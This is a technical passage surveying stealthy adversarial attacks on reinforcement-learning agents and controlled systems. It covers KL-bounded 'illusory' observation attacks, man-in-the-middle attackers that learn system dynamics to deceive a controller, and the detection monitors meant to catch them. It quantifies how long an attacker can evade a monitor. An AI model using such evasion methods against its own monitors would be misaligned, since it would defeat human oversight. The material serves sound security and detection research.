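$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

Here $R$ is the victim's return and $\nu$ is the attacker's policy. $\rho$ is the distribution over the victim's sequence of observations and actions in a normal episode, and $\rho_\nu$ is the corresponding distribution under attack. Each false observation may depend on the true state and on all of the victim's past observations and actions. The attacker needs this history because a monitor can check whether each observation is consistent with the earlier ones.

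With $\epsilon = 0$, the attack is a perfect illusion, which no test on the victim's data can detect. With any larger $\epsilon$, the limit applies to a single episode, so evidence accumulates if the attacker repeats the attack.

The one-step example with two starting states shows what an attacker gives up by going beyond a perfect illusion. The victim starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. It has to choose the action that suits the state, and its expected return without an attack is 1. The published returns are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and 0 for a wrong action.

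If the attacker always swaps the two observations, the return is 0, but the victim sees A in two episodes out of three instead of one. The evidence per episode is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}$$

After about 20 episodes, the data are a hundred times as likely under an attack as without one. Franzmeyer and colleagues give a divergence of about 0.11 for this attack, roughly half the calculated value, but they don't include a derivation.

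The perfect illusion always misreports A but misreports B only half the time. The victim chooses correctly only when the state is B and the attacker leaves the observation alone, so its return is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. The attacker can therefore do five-sixths of the possible damage without leaving evidence, but doing more damage leaves some. Misreporting B three-quarters of the time halves the remaining return to 1/12 and gives a monitor about 0.06 nats of evidence per episode, so the monitor needs almost 80 episodes to reach odds of a hundred to one.

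### Perfect illusions in control tasks

The same idea works in longer tasks if the start is random. Franzmeyer and colleagues used environments whose starting states are distributed symmetrically around a center $c$. The attacker replaces the true starting state $s_0$ with its mirror image, $2c - s_0$, which is just as likely. The false observations continue from that state and depend on the victim's actions but not on the real system. In a cart-pole task, where the victim moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the victim balances the false pole while its actions make the real one fall.

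Perfect illusions don't strictly need symmetry, though the mirror image makes the attack more harmful. An attacker could draw a false starting state at random from the usual distribution of starting states and continue from there, much like the patient attacker in the warehouse. This is less harmful because some of the reported starting states are correct by chance. In the one-step example, random reports in the usual proportions leave the victim with a return of 4/9, compared with 1/6 for the best perfect illusion.

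A perfect illusion also has to match everything the monitor records, and the cart-pole attack does not match episode length. An episode ends when the real pole falls. Under attack, this happened after about 30 steps on average, compared with the full 500 without an attack, even though the victim's observations should still have shown a pole under control. A detector that scores only the observations would miss this, but a monitor that also logged episode lengths could notice it after one episode. The pole would already have fallen by then, so the monitor could protect only later episodes.

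### Learning an approximate illusion

When the attacker accepts some evidence, Franzmeyer and colleagues train the attack with a method called dual ascent. It puts a price $\lambda$ on evidence and alternates between two updates. The attacker first improves its policy at the current price, by reducing

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,\bigl(D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) - \epsilon\bigr)$$

The penalty weight then changes by an amount proportional to $D - \epsilon$, but never falls below zero. It rises when the attack leaves more evidence than the limit $\epsilon$ allows and falls when it leaves less. In the one-step example, where the researchers could calculate the divergence exactly, this kept the attack close to its limit.

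For longer tasks the divergence is much harder to calculate. It equals the cross-entropy between normal and attacked data minus the entropy of normal data, and only the cross-entropy depends on the attack. To find it, the attacker must know how likely the attacked system is to produce a given sequence of observations. That probability is an average over every true history that could lie behind the sequence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives an upper bound on the cross-entropy, which the attacker can estimate from samples:

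$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log \nu\bigl(o_t^i \,\big|\, s_t^i,\, \text{history}\bigr)$$

The observations $o$ come from normal episodes and the states $s$ are separate samples of the true system.

The bound is safe for the attacker because it never understates the divergence, but it can be extremely loose. In the one-step example, the observation under the perfect illusion is never A when the state is A. Whenever the sampled observation and the sampled state are both A, the formula takes the logarithm of zero. The estimated divergence is then infinite, although the true divergence is zero.

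In the control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler stand-in for the KL divergence. They used the environment's rules to predict each observation from the previous false observation and the victim's action, then averaged the squared difference between the predicted and false observations over the last 50 steps. With Gaussian noise of constant size, this average would be proportional to the KL divergence. But the benchmark simulators are deterministic after the random start, so a monitor with an exact copy of the simulator could detect any deviation from the prediction. The learned attacks are hard to detect only for monitors that predict the next observation imperfectly.

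### Damage and detection in four simulated tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on Pendulum and CartPole, where the victim balances a pendulum or a pole, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where it moves a simulated body forward. They ran 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The detector learned to predict normal observations and gave each step an anomaly score. A CUSUM rule with a false-alarm rate of about 3% added up these scores.

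The table gives the victim's average score, with the share of episodes the detector flagged in brackets. The researchers trained the conventional attack with reinforcement learning to do as much damage as possible within a limit on the size of each change. This limit was 0.2 per step for the conventional attack and the learned illusory attack, and 1 per step for the perfect illusion.

| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusion |
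|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Staying hidden reduces an attack's damage much more in some tasks than in others. The learned illusory attack did over 99% as much damage as the conventional one in CartPole, and between 66% and 71% in the other three tasks. The perfect illusion did 96% as much in CartPole but only 16% as much in Hopper, despite its larger budget. With a budget of 0.05 per step, the learned illusory attack did between 55% and 99% as much damage as the conventional attack, and the detector flagged at most 1.5% of its episodes.

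The researchers then recalculated the scores, assuming that detection prevents all the damage in a flagged episode. The conventional attacks' scores fell to almost nothing, while those of the learned illusory attacks barely changed and were the highest on average. This assumption favors the defender. In CartPole, the conventional attack makes the pole fall after about nine steps, so the detector would have to raise the alarm and the operator would have to react within those nine steps to prevent any damage. Later detection can help only in the next episode.

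The detection rates are also low partly because the researchers adjusted the evidence limit in each task to the sensitivity of this particular detector. An attacker who didn't know which detector the victim used would have to guess the right limit.

In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the learned illusory episodes but about 3% of normal ones, or about 30 alarms per 1,000 episodes. The attack's training penalized prediction errors, so its observations may have been more predictable than real ones. If so, a monitor that also looked for unusually low anomaly scores might have caught it.

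Franzmeyer and colleagues turned to detection because making the victim's policy more robust did little against large changes. Averaging the policy over randomly perturbed observations improved the victim's performance under attack by 61% when the attack budget was 0.05, but by only 15% when it was 0.2. Training the victim against an adversary improved performance by 10% and 8%, respectively.

They also tested whether people could see the attacks. Ten graduate students watched a video of the normal Pendulum and CartPole systems, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. The students called 34% of the unattacked clips suspicious, compared with 32% of those with illusory attacks and more than 80% of those with conventional attacks.

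The study is too small to show that people cannot detect illusory attacks. Each of the first two percentages has an uncertainty of about 11 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants had no training beyond the introductory video, and the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. The researchers also added an extra penalty on the illusory attack's largest changes for the study. An operator who watches the same machine every day would have a better chance of detecting an attack.

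### What the attacker has to know

Both methods require knowledge of the environment's dynamics. The linear program needs the transition probabilities and the victim's policy, and the perfect illusion needs a simulator that can continue any false sequence. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attacker the true transition function. An attacker without it would have to estimate it from recorded interactions, and any error in the estimate would give the monitor evidence of the attack.

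The perfect illusion attack needs no information about the victim's policy because it responds to whatever the victim does, but the damage it causes depends on the victim. In Hopper, the victim lost less than a third of its score even though it was responding to an imaginary body.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that creates false images without the transition function. The attacker trains a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images, on clean interactions with the environment, so that it learns to produce images that fit a given history. During the attack, the attacker uses the victim's Q-function to steer the model toward images that make the victim choose low-value actions, and a second network to steer it away from unrealistic images. The attack therefore requires access to the victim's policy and Q-function,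 which the perfect illusion does not. Fitting the history is close to the aim of an illusory attack, but making a sequence look realistic does not provide a calculated limit on the evidence it leaves.

Other recent work still measures stealth one observation at a time. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests its attack by giving two detectors 1,000 falsified states from each attack method, in three Atari games. Such a test can detect a state that looks abnormal on its own, but it would miss the crude warehouse attack, in which every reading of 4 is ordinary and only the run of 4s is suspicious.

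Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, compared the illusory attack with their own attack on DreamerV3, an agent that keeps an internal summary of the images it has seen. All attacks could change each pixel by at most 24 levels out of 255. The illusory attack lowered the victim's score on a walking task from 952 to 795 and its score in the game Pong from 21 to 16. The new attack lowered the scores to 704 and 3. These scores are averages over only five episodes.

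Wang and colleagues judged stealth by how similar the altered images were to the originals and how smoothly the alterations changed between frames. The illusory attack was less smooth than their own attack in both tasks. But these measures don't show how much evidence a monitor with a model of the environment would get. The tight limit on pixel changes also removes the illusory attack's main advantage, its ability to make very large changes as long as they are consistent with each other.

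## How long an attacker must watch before it can imitate the environment

When an attacker must estimate the environment's transition function from recorded interactions, the errors in the estimate determine how long the attack stays hidden. Control engineers call such an attack learning-based and have studied it mainly for a man-in-the-middle attacker.

The attacker first eavesdrops, recording sensor readings and commands, and fits a model of how the system responds. It then takes over the channel, sending harmful commands to the real system and false readings to the controller. It computes these readings from the model and the controller's own commands, so the system appears to respond normally even as the harmful commands drive it toward failure.

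A simpler method is to record some normal readings and play them back in a loop. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods in simulations of a system with one state variable. An attacker who had fitted a model to 8 steps deceived the controller more often than one who replayed a recording of 20 steps. A model can generate new random disturbances at every step, while the loop repeats the same 20, so if their variance happens to be unusual, it stays unusual throughout the attack.

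Eavesdropping leaves no evidence, but it can be slow, especially when the system spends much of its time in a steady state, as *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes. An attacker who injects test signals learns faster but makes the system behave abnormally. Noise always leaves some error, but a finite number of samples is enough to learn a noiseless linear system exactly. In *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks*, Mattos, Bhaya and colleagues (2026) needed 45 samples for a simulated motor.

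### Deception time in a linear system

Rangi and colleagues worked out how this error affects detection in linear systems. With one state variable, the system follows

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + u_k + w_k$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the controller's command and $w$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The controller knows the gain $a$, but the attacker has only an estimate $\hat a$. After the takeover, the attacker generates false readings $v$ from the same equation, with its own noise and with $\hat a$ in place of $a$.

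The controller's prediction error is then the usual noise plus $(\hat a - a)v$. This extra term acts like the shift $d$ in the earlier Gaussian example, so the average evidence per step is

$$I = \frac{(\hat a - a)^2\; \mathbb{E}[v^2]}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the attacker estimates the gain by least squares, choosing the value that best fits $L$ observed steps. Its expected squared error is then about $\sigma^2/(L\,\mathbb{E}[x^2])$, which gives

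$$I \approx \frac{1}{2L}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[v^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}$$

If the false readings vary as much as the real ones did, the evidence per step is simply $1/(2L)$, and the noise level makes no difference. Since a monitor needs about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ nats for error probabilities of order $\epsilon$, the attack stays hidden for about

$$D \approx 2L \ln(1/\epsilon)$$

steps. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, each step of eavesdropping gives the attacker about nine steps of deception, so 100 steps give about 920.

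Rangi and colleagues define the deception time as the time from the takeover until the controller can reach a decision with a miss probability of at most $\epsilon\ln(1/\epsilon)$. A version of Wald's test achieves their lower bound on this time, but it needs the attacker's estimate $\hat a$ to calculate how likely the readings would be under the attack. A real controller would not have this estimate and would probably take longer.

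The deception time also varies widely by chance. The 920-step figure applies to an attacker whose squared error equals its expected value. About half of attackers who listen for 100 steps would have an error small enough to last more than 2,000 steps, while one in twenty would last fewer than 240. This is why the theorems relating listening time to deception time hold only with a stated probability.

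Larger systems take longer to learn. A system with $M$ state variables has $M^2$ unknown coefficients, and each one adds about $1/(2L)$ nats per step. With ten variables, an attacker would have to listen for 10,000 steps to get 920 steps of deception, which took only 100 steps of listening in the simplest case.

The same reasoning applies to the patient attacker in the warehouse example, who estimates how often counts of 4, 2 and 0 occur. Two of the three proportions are free to vary, so after $L$ evenings of listening, each evening of false counts gives a monitor that knows the true proportions about $1/L$ nats of evidence. After ninety evenings of listening, the attacker could send false counts for about 410 evenings before that monitor reached 1% error rates.

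The ratio $\mathbb{E}[v^2]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ matters when operating conditions change. An attacker that has observed only the steady state has a poor estimate of the gain, but it also has only small movements to imitate. If the operator changes the target so that the readings swing ten times as widely, the evidence per step rises a hundredfold, and the 920 steps fall to about nine. A defender could therefore test for an attacker by occasionally running the system outside its usual range.

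### An attacker who keeps learning

The formula for $D$ assumes that the attacker stops learning when it takes over. But a man-in-the-middle attacker continues to see the real state throughout the attack and can use it to improve its model. After $k$ steps in total, the evidence per step is about $1/(2k)$. By step $n$ the total is

$$\sum_{k=L}^{n} \frac{1}{2k} \approx \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{n}{L}$$

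This reaches $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ only when $n = L/\epsilon^2$. With 100 steps of eavesdropping and $\epsilon$ at 1%, the attack stays hidden for about a million steps instead of 920. The harmful commands may speed up the learning, because large movements of the real system are easier to distinguish from noise. The attacker can also inject test signals at this stage without exposing them, since the controller sees only the false readings.

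This result is hard to reconcile with another theorem by Rangi and colleagues. They state that to stay hidden for $D$ steps, an attacker must eavesdrop for at least a time proportional to $D/\ln(1/\epsilon)$. They apply this bound even to attackers who keep learning, as long as their error never grows. Their proof shows that eavesdropping for that long is sufficient, but they then conclude that it is necessary, which does not follow.

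The conclusion is reasonable, except in lucky cases, for an attacker who stops learning at the takeover, because in a stable system the expected squared error of an unbiased estimate from $L$ noisy steps cannot shrink faster than $1/L$. The initial listening period matters much less for an attacker who keeps learning. It mainly has to be long enough to get the attacker through the first steps after the takeover, when the model is least accurate.

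### Monitors with a fixed tolerance

A likelihood-ratio test can eventually detect any fixed error in the attacker's model. Khojasteh and colleagues studied a simpler monitor, which averages the squared prediction errors and raises an alarm if the average differs from the normal noise variance by more than a set tolerance. In the long run, the attacker's error adds $(\hat a - a)^2\,\mathbb{E}[v^2]$ to this average. If this amount is smaller than the tolerance, the monitor is unlikely to detect the attack however long it runs.

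In one simulation, the true gain and the noise variance were both 1, the tolerance was 0.1, and the controller canceled 88% of the state at each step. An attacker who estimated the gain at 1.25 would add about 0.07 to the average and stay within the tolerance. But the best sequential test, with error rates of 1%, would detect this attacker after about 130 steps.

Khojasteh and colleagues proved a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success against this monitor:

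$$P(\text{undetected}) \ge 1 - \frac{2}{(1+\delta\beta)^{L/2}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerance and $1/\beta$ is the average squared false reading. In another example, $\delta\beta$ was 0.11, and the bound guarantees the attacker a 95% chance of success after 71 steps of eavesdropping, even if the monitor has unlimited data from the attack.

They also proved an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success, based on how many bits of information the recording contains about the gain. The bound holds for every learning algorithm, and unlike the theorem about listening time, it limits how well an attacker can do with a given recording. But it is loose. In the same example, where the gain could be anything from −0.9 to 0.9, the bound allows an attacker who has recorded nothing a 69% chance of success. Guessing that the gain is zero would succeed only 37% of the time.

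A smaller tolerance would catch more attackers but cause more false alarms. Rangi and colleagues also used a tolerance of 0.1 in a simulation with 800 steps and noise variance 1, and they describe the false-alarm rate as negligible. But the average of 800 squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the tolerance is only two standard deviations and the false-alarm rate should be about 5%.

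### Control energy

The controller's commands affect how large the false readings are, and larger readings make the attacker's error easier to detect. Rangi and colleagues derived the minimum control energy, meaning the average squared command, that the controller needs to detect an attack within $D$ steps on average:

$$R \ge \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln(1/\epsilon)}{(\hat a - a)^2\, D}$$

Faster detection therefore needs more energy. With a noise variance of 1, a gain error of 0.1 and $\epsilon$ at 1%, detection within 100 steps requires an average squared command of at least 9.2, and detection within 50 steps requires twice as much. The introduction to their paper wrongly describes energy as rising in proportion to $D$, but the theorem and its proof support the inverse relation.

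The theorem applies only if the false readings are, on average, no larger than the commands. This condition fails for a stable system that receives no commands, because noise keeps its readings moving. Evidence of an attack therefore accumulates without any control energy.

The theorem also takes the attacker's error as given, although the controller's commands affect it. If the controller always adds random noise to its commands, the real readings are also larger while the attacker is eavesdropping. Suppose the noise makes the average squared reading ten times as large in both phases. The attacker's expected squared error then falls to a tenth, and the evidence per step is still $1/(2L)$. Khojasteh and colleagues acknowledge that strong noise can speed up some learning algorithms.

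Both papers nevertheless report simulations in which added noise of variance 9 or 16 reduced the attacker's success at a given listening time. The simple formula doesn't predict this, so the benefit may come from something it leaves out, such as the irregular behavior of estimates from very short recordings. The noise would help more if it began after the attacker had stopped learning, but the controller doesn't know when that happens.

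### When the defender has only a learned Q-function

The controllers discussed so far know the system exactly. A victim trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learns values without a model of the transitions, has only an estimated Q-function with its own errors. Rani and Franceschetti proposed a test for this case in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They revised it in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and compared how much data the attacker and the victim need.

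The test uses the Bellman equation, which states that the optimal value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. At each step, the monitor calculates how far the data depart from this:

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

The monitor averages these Bellman deviations separately for each state-action pair. If the Q-function were exact, every average would tend to zero in normal operation. If it is wrong by at most $\eta$, the first term can contribute an error of up to $\eta$ and the last up to $\gamma\eta$, so the averages end up between $-(1+\gamma)\eta$ and $(1+\gamma)\eta$. The monitor raises the alarm if any average is outside this range, ignoring pairs that it has seen too rarely.

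During an attack, the next states come from the attacker's model $\hat P$. The rewards fit the false states. Each average then shifts by an amount that depends on the error in the model:

$$\Phi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bigl[P(s'|s,a) - \hat P(s'|s,a)\bigr]\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here $V$ is the value function of the optimal policy. The size of the shift is the value drift, and the minimum value drift $\Phi_{\min}$ is its smallest size over all pairs of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that, given unlimited data from the attack, the test detects it and avoids false alarms with high probability if

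$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\eta$$

The factor of two is needed because errors in the Q-function can mask up to $(1+\gamma)\eta$ of the drift, and the rest must still exceed the threshold.

With $\gamma = 0.4$ and a Q-error of 0.05, the threshold is 0.07, and the drift must exceed 0.14 to guarantee detection. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a next state worth 5 or one worth 3, including the reward and the discounted future value. If the attacker's model gives the better state a probability of 60%, the expected value is 4.2 instead of 4. The drift is then 0.2, so detection is guaranteed. If the model gives 55%, the drift is 0.1 and the attack may go unnoticed.

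The attacker's natural estimate of each transition probability is the transition's relative frequency in its recording. Rani and Franceschetti show that this gives the lowest expected squared drift among unbiased estimates, and that the drift shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. In the example, the typical drift after $n$ visits is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the attacker must see the action about 51 times to reduce it to 0.14.

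In the earlier version of the test, the defender had to know a lower limit on the attacker's error to set the threshold. The new threshold depends only on the discount factor and the defender's own Q-error. The defender still needs an upper limit on that error, which is difficult to find without knowing the true Q-function. Rani and Franceschetti suggest estimating this limit with bootstrap methods, which repeat the calculation on resampled data.

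The test also misses any modeling error that leaves the expected value unchanged. Suppose three next states worth 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, but the attacker's model never predicts the middle one and gives the other two probability one half each. The expected value remains 4, so the drift is zero. A monitor with the true transition probabilities would still gain about 0.41 nats of evidence from each visit.

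The guarantee doesn't specify how long detection takes. In the two-outcome example, the average deviation after 100 visits has a standard error of 0.1, which is larger than the threshold of 0.07. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take about 1,000 visits to the same pair, and the attack may have finished by then.

### Late and intermittent attacks

Rani and Franceschetti extend the result to an attack that starts after the monitor does. The long-run averages are the same, so the guarantee still holds, but a long period without an attack delays detection. Suppose the drift is 0.5 and the pair has had 10,000 normal visits. The average is certain to pass the threshold only once false data make up 28% of all visits, which takes about 3,900 more visits. Wald's test has the same weakness when an attack can start at any time. The defender can reduce the delay by restarting the averages regularly.

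An attacker can also switch the attack on and off. If it attacks a fraction $\nu$ of the time, the condition becomes

$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\eta$$

If the drift is 0.5 and the guarantee requires 0.14, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who is active at most 28% of the time. Such an attacker does less damage, unless a short attack is enough to cause a failure. A monitor that looked at recent visits separately might still notice each burst.

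### Whether the condition is necessary

Rani and Franceschetti describe their condition as necessary and sufficient, but the test uses the largest average deviation, while the condition concerns the smallest drift. Suppose the victim keeps visiting two state-action pairs, with drifts of 0.01 and 0.5. The condition fails because 0.01 is less than 0.14. But the second pair's average deviation will be at least 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.43, far above the threshold of 0.07, so the monitor will still detect the attack.

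The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary in general. The smallest drift would matter if the guarantee had to hold for every policy, including one that eventually visits only the pair with the smallest drift. For any particular policy, one large drift among the pairs it keeps visiting is enough. Even this requirement is stricter than necessary, because it assumes the errors in the Q-function mask as much of the drift as possible.

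With 33 state-action pairs and equally accurate estimates for each, the largest drift would typically be almost ninety times the smallest. The earlier paper avoided this mismatch by placing a lower bound on the largest deviation.

### Comparing the two learning times

The attacker's drift shrinks as one over the square root of its learning time $t_b$, and the defender's Q-error shrinks at the same rate in its own learning time $t_a$. To keep its error below the drift, the defender must therefore learn for a time proportional to the attacker's. Rani and Franceschetti give the relation as

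$$t_a \propto t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

The test environment is a random walk with 11 positions. The victim chooses to step left, stay or step right. It reaches the intended position 60% of the time and otherwise misses by one or two positions. The reward is 5 at the center and falls by 1 with each position away from it, to 0 at the ends. The discount factor is 0.4 throughout.

In single runs, the victim trained on five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker on one such episode. The largest average deviation stayed below the threshold without an attack and settled above it during an attack. Further experiments varied both learning times, with 1,000 trials for each combination. A roughly straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates. This supports the proportional relation for this environment and discount factor, but the analysis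 of these trials covers only detections, not false alarms.

The simulation may not satisfy the condition on the smallest drift, although the test still detected attacks. Rani and Franceschetti describe the two end positions as absorbing, meaning that the walk never leaves them. If so, an attacker who has seen one step from an end position has learned that transition exactly, so the smallest drift is zero and the condition cannot hold.

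The factor that depends on $\gamma$ matters more in practice than the proportionality. It is about 9 at $\gamma = 0.4$, about 3,600 at 0.9 and about 4 million at 0.99. These values show how quickly the defender's disadvantage could grow as the victim looks further ahead, though they are not exact ratios of learning times because the relation leaves out a constant. This simulation is an easy case because, at $\gamma = 0.4$, a reward three steps ahead counts for only about 6% of its value.

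Some of this growth may come from how the comparison treats values. With a higher discount factor, the values of different states can lie further apart, so the same error in the attacker's model can cause a larger drift. If these gaps grow as fast as they can, in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the factor falls to $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)$, or about 400 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The defender's learning rule could greatly increase the time it needs to learn. Rani and Franceschetti take the cubic term from earlier work by He, Zhou and Gu and do not prove it for the Q-learning in their simulation, which uses a step size of $1/n$ at the $n$th visit. If all the Q-values start too low by the same amount, each update removes only a fraction $(1-\gamma)/n$ of the error, so the error shrinks as $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 0.4$ this is slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, consistent with the straight line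 in the simulation. At $\gamma = 0.9$, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. The defender's learning time would then have to grow as the fifth power of the attacker's, though a different step size could avoid this.

A defender might avoid most of the penalty by recording the average Bellman deviation of each pair during clean interactions and looking for changes, instead of calculating a threshold from the worst possible Q-error. An error in the Q-function would affect the clean and attacked averages similarly, so it would largely cancel. The accuracy of the comparison would then depend mainly on the number of clean visits, without the cubic factor.

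Rani and Franceschetti also claim that every detection method needs at least a time proportional to the attacker's watching time. Their proof starts from the condition for their own test, so it does not cover other methods. The claim is still plausible when the defender must learn the environment from data, because a defender with much less data than the attacker cannot tell the attacker's errors from its own. The proof that their test needs only proportional time also has a gap, because it treats the rate at which the drift shrinks as a lower limit on the drift. Their earlier theorem gives only an upper limit, and a lucky attacker's drift can be much smaller.

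These results cover systems with a finite number of states or with linear dynamics. Rani's thesis, *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection of Man-In-The-Middle-Attacks*, addresses the model-free problem for both kinds of system. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and neural networks to future work. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so a defender could no longer treat each average as a separate check on one state and action, and an attacker could no longer learn the environment by counting transitions.

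## How many interactions an attacker needs with deep reinforcement learning

Walking robots and video games almost never return to exactly the same state, so an attacker usually trains a neural network to attack them. No simple formula gives the number of interactions this takes. In experiments, attackers have used between zero and 20 million steps in a single training run, depending mainly on what they already knew.

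### The victim as part of the environment

When attacker and victim share an environment, the next state depends on both the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$. If the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim's choice as one more source of chance:

$$T_\alpha(s'|s,a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu|s)\,T(s'|s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

As in an attack on observations, the attacker then faces its own Markov decision process and can use any reinforcement-learning algorithm to search for the best attack. In the warehouse, a customer who wants to cause shortages would see the controller's policy only as the rule for how the shelves refill overnight. The customer could find the most damaging pattern of purchases without knowing that there is a controller.

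Gleave and colleagues point out that even an attacker who knows the exact rules of the game has to learn, because $T_\alpha$ contains the victim's unknown policy. The same applies to a black-box attacker who falsifies observations.

This works only while the victim stays fixed. When Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against one of their attackers, it learned to resist that attacker, but a new training run produced another attacker that beat it. A defender who updates the policy regularly can therefore force the attacker to retrain repeatedly.

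The state $s$ must also include any memory the victim has. In three of the four games, the victims had recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. The attacker cannot see this memory, so the victim may react differently in two situations that look identical to the attacker. This generally slows the attacker's learning.

### What determines the number of steps

Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common on-policy algorithm. It collects a batch of data with its current policy and estimates how to improve the expected return $J$:

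$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A(s,a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a|s)\bigr]$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice in state $s$. The expectation is over the states and actions that the current policy produces. A batch of data no longer represents the policy once the policy has changed, so PPO makes a few small updates with each batch and then discards it.

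Off-policy algorithms such as deep Q-networks (DQN) and soft actor-critic (SAC) keep their data. They learn a Q-function by moving $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. The target is valid whichever policy chose the original action $a$, so the algorithm can store every interaction and reuse it many times.

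This gives an off-policy attacker an advantage over an on-policy one, because it can fill its store with recordings of the victim playing ordinary opponents, without any exposed interactions. But these recordings rarely show what the victim does in strange situations, such as facing an opponent who lies on the floor, so the attacker would still have to create those situations itself.

Model-based algorithms learn to predict the next state and reward, then test actions in that model. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one. Before each action, the algorithm simulates many sequences of up to six actions, scores them by their predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the states they lead to, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. After every real step, it trains on a batch of 256 recorded sequences.

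A planner that uses a learned model tends to pick action sequences whose return the model overestimates. Evers and colleagues reduce this error by averaging over four models and over predictions of different lengths. An attacker who plans this way needs a model that predicts both the victim's reactions and the physics. If the model is wrong about the victim, the attack may work only in the model, and the attacker can discover this only through a real interaction.

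The number of interactions an attacker needs depends as much on the reward as on the algorithm. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker picks the right one of four options at each of ten steps. If the attacker gets no reward until it succeeds, random play will find the attack about once in a million episodes. With a reward for each correct choice, it can learn the whole sequence in a few dozen episodes at most.

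Gleave and colleagues rewarded their attackers only at the end of a game, for winning. In the game where a blocker must stop a runner, an opponent that moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so an untrained attacker would need about a hundred games or more to get its first win. In their penalty shootout, opponents that moved at random or not at all won up to 30% to 50% of games.

An attacker may not know the victim's reward. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker that adds neutral agents to a strategy game or a driving simulation. These agents neither fight nor help the victims, but they can get in the way. The attacker builds its own reward from visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victims and delays to their task. It sees only part of the map, so it uses a recurrent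 network to estimate the reward at each step.

The number of things the attacker can change also affects how many interactions the attack needs. An attacker who replaces the victim's actions has only as many options as the victim, while one who alters a 64-by-64-pixel color image has to choose 12,288 numbers at every step. For their attack on DreamerV3, Wang and colleagues first calculated changes to recorded images that lowered the victim's estimate of its future reward. Most of these changes were combinations of a few patterns, so during the attack they searched over only 32 numbers per image. Finding the patterns required full access to the victim's network.

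A larger observation space can also help the attacker, because it may contain more weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues found that humanoid victims, whose observations include more values describing their opponents, were much easier to attack than four-legged ones.

### Sample efficiency on a common benchmark

Many recent comparisons use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with scores from 0 to 1,000. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and the model-based algorithm TD-MPC2 on 18 of these tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps than PPO, but PPO often produced a good policy in less time because it ran in 2,048 simulators at once, while the other two each used one.

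Researchers give the algorithms training steps in a similar order. In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot environments, PPO gets at least twelve times as many steps as SAC. *FlashSAC* (2026) compares algorithms after one million steps but gives PPO four million. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports scores after one million steps for several newer algorithms, including its own off-policy method, SimbaV2.

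| Family | Algorithm | Steps per task on the DeepMind Control Suite |
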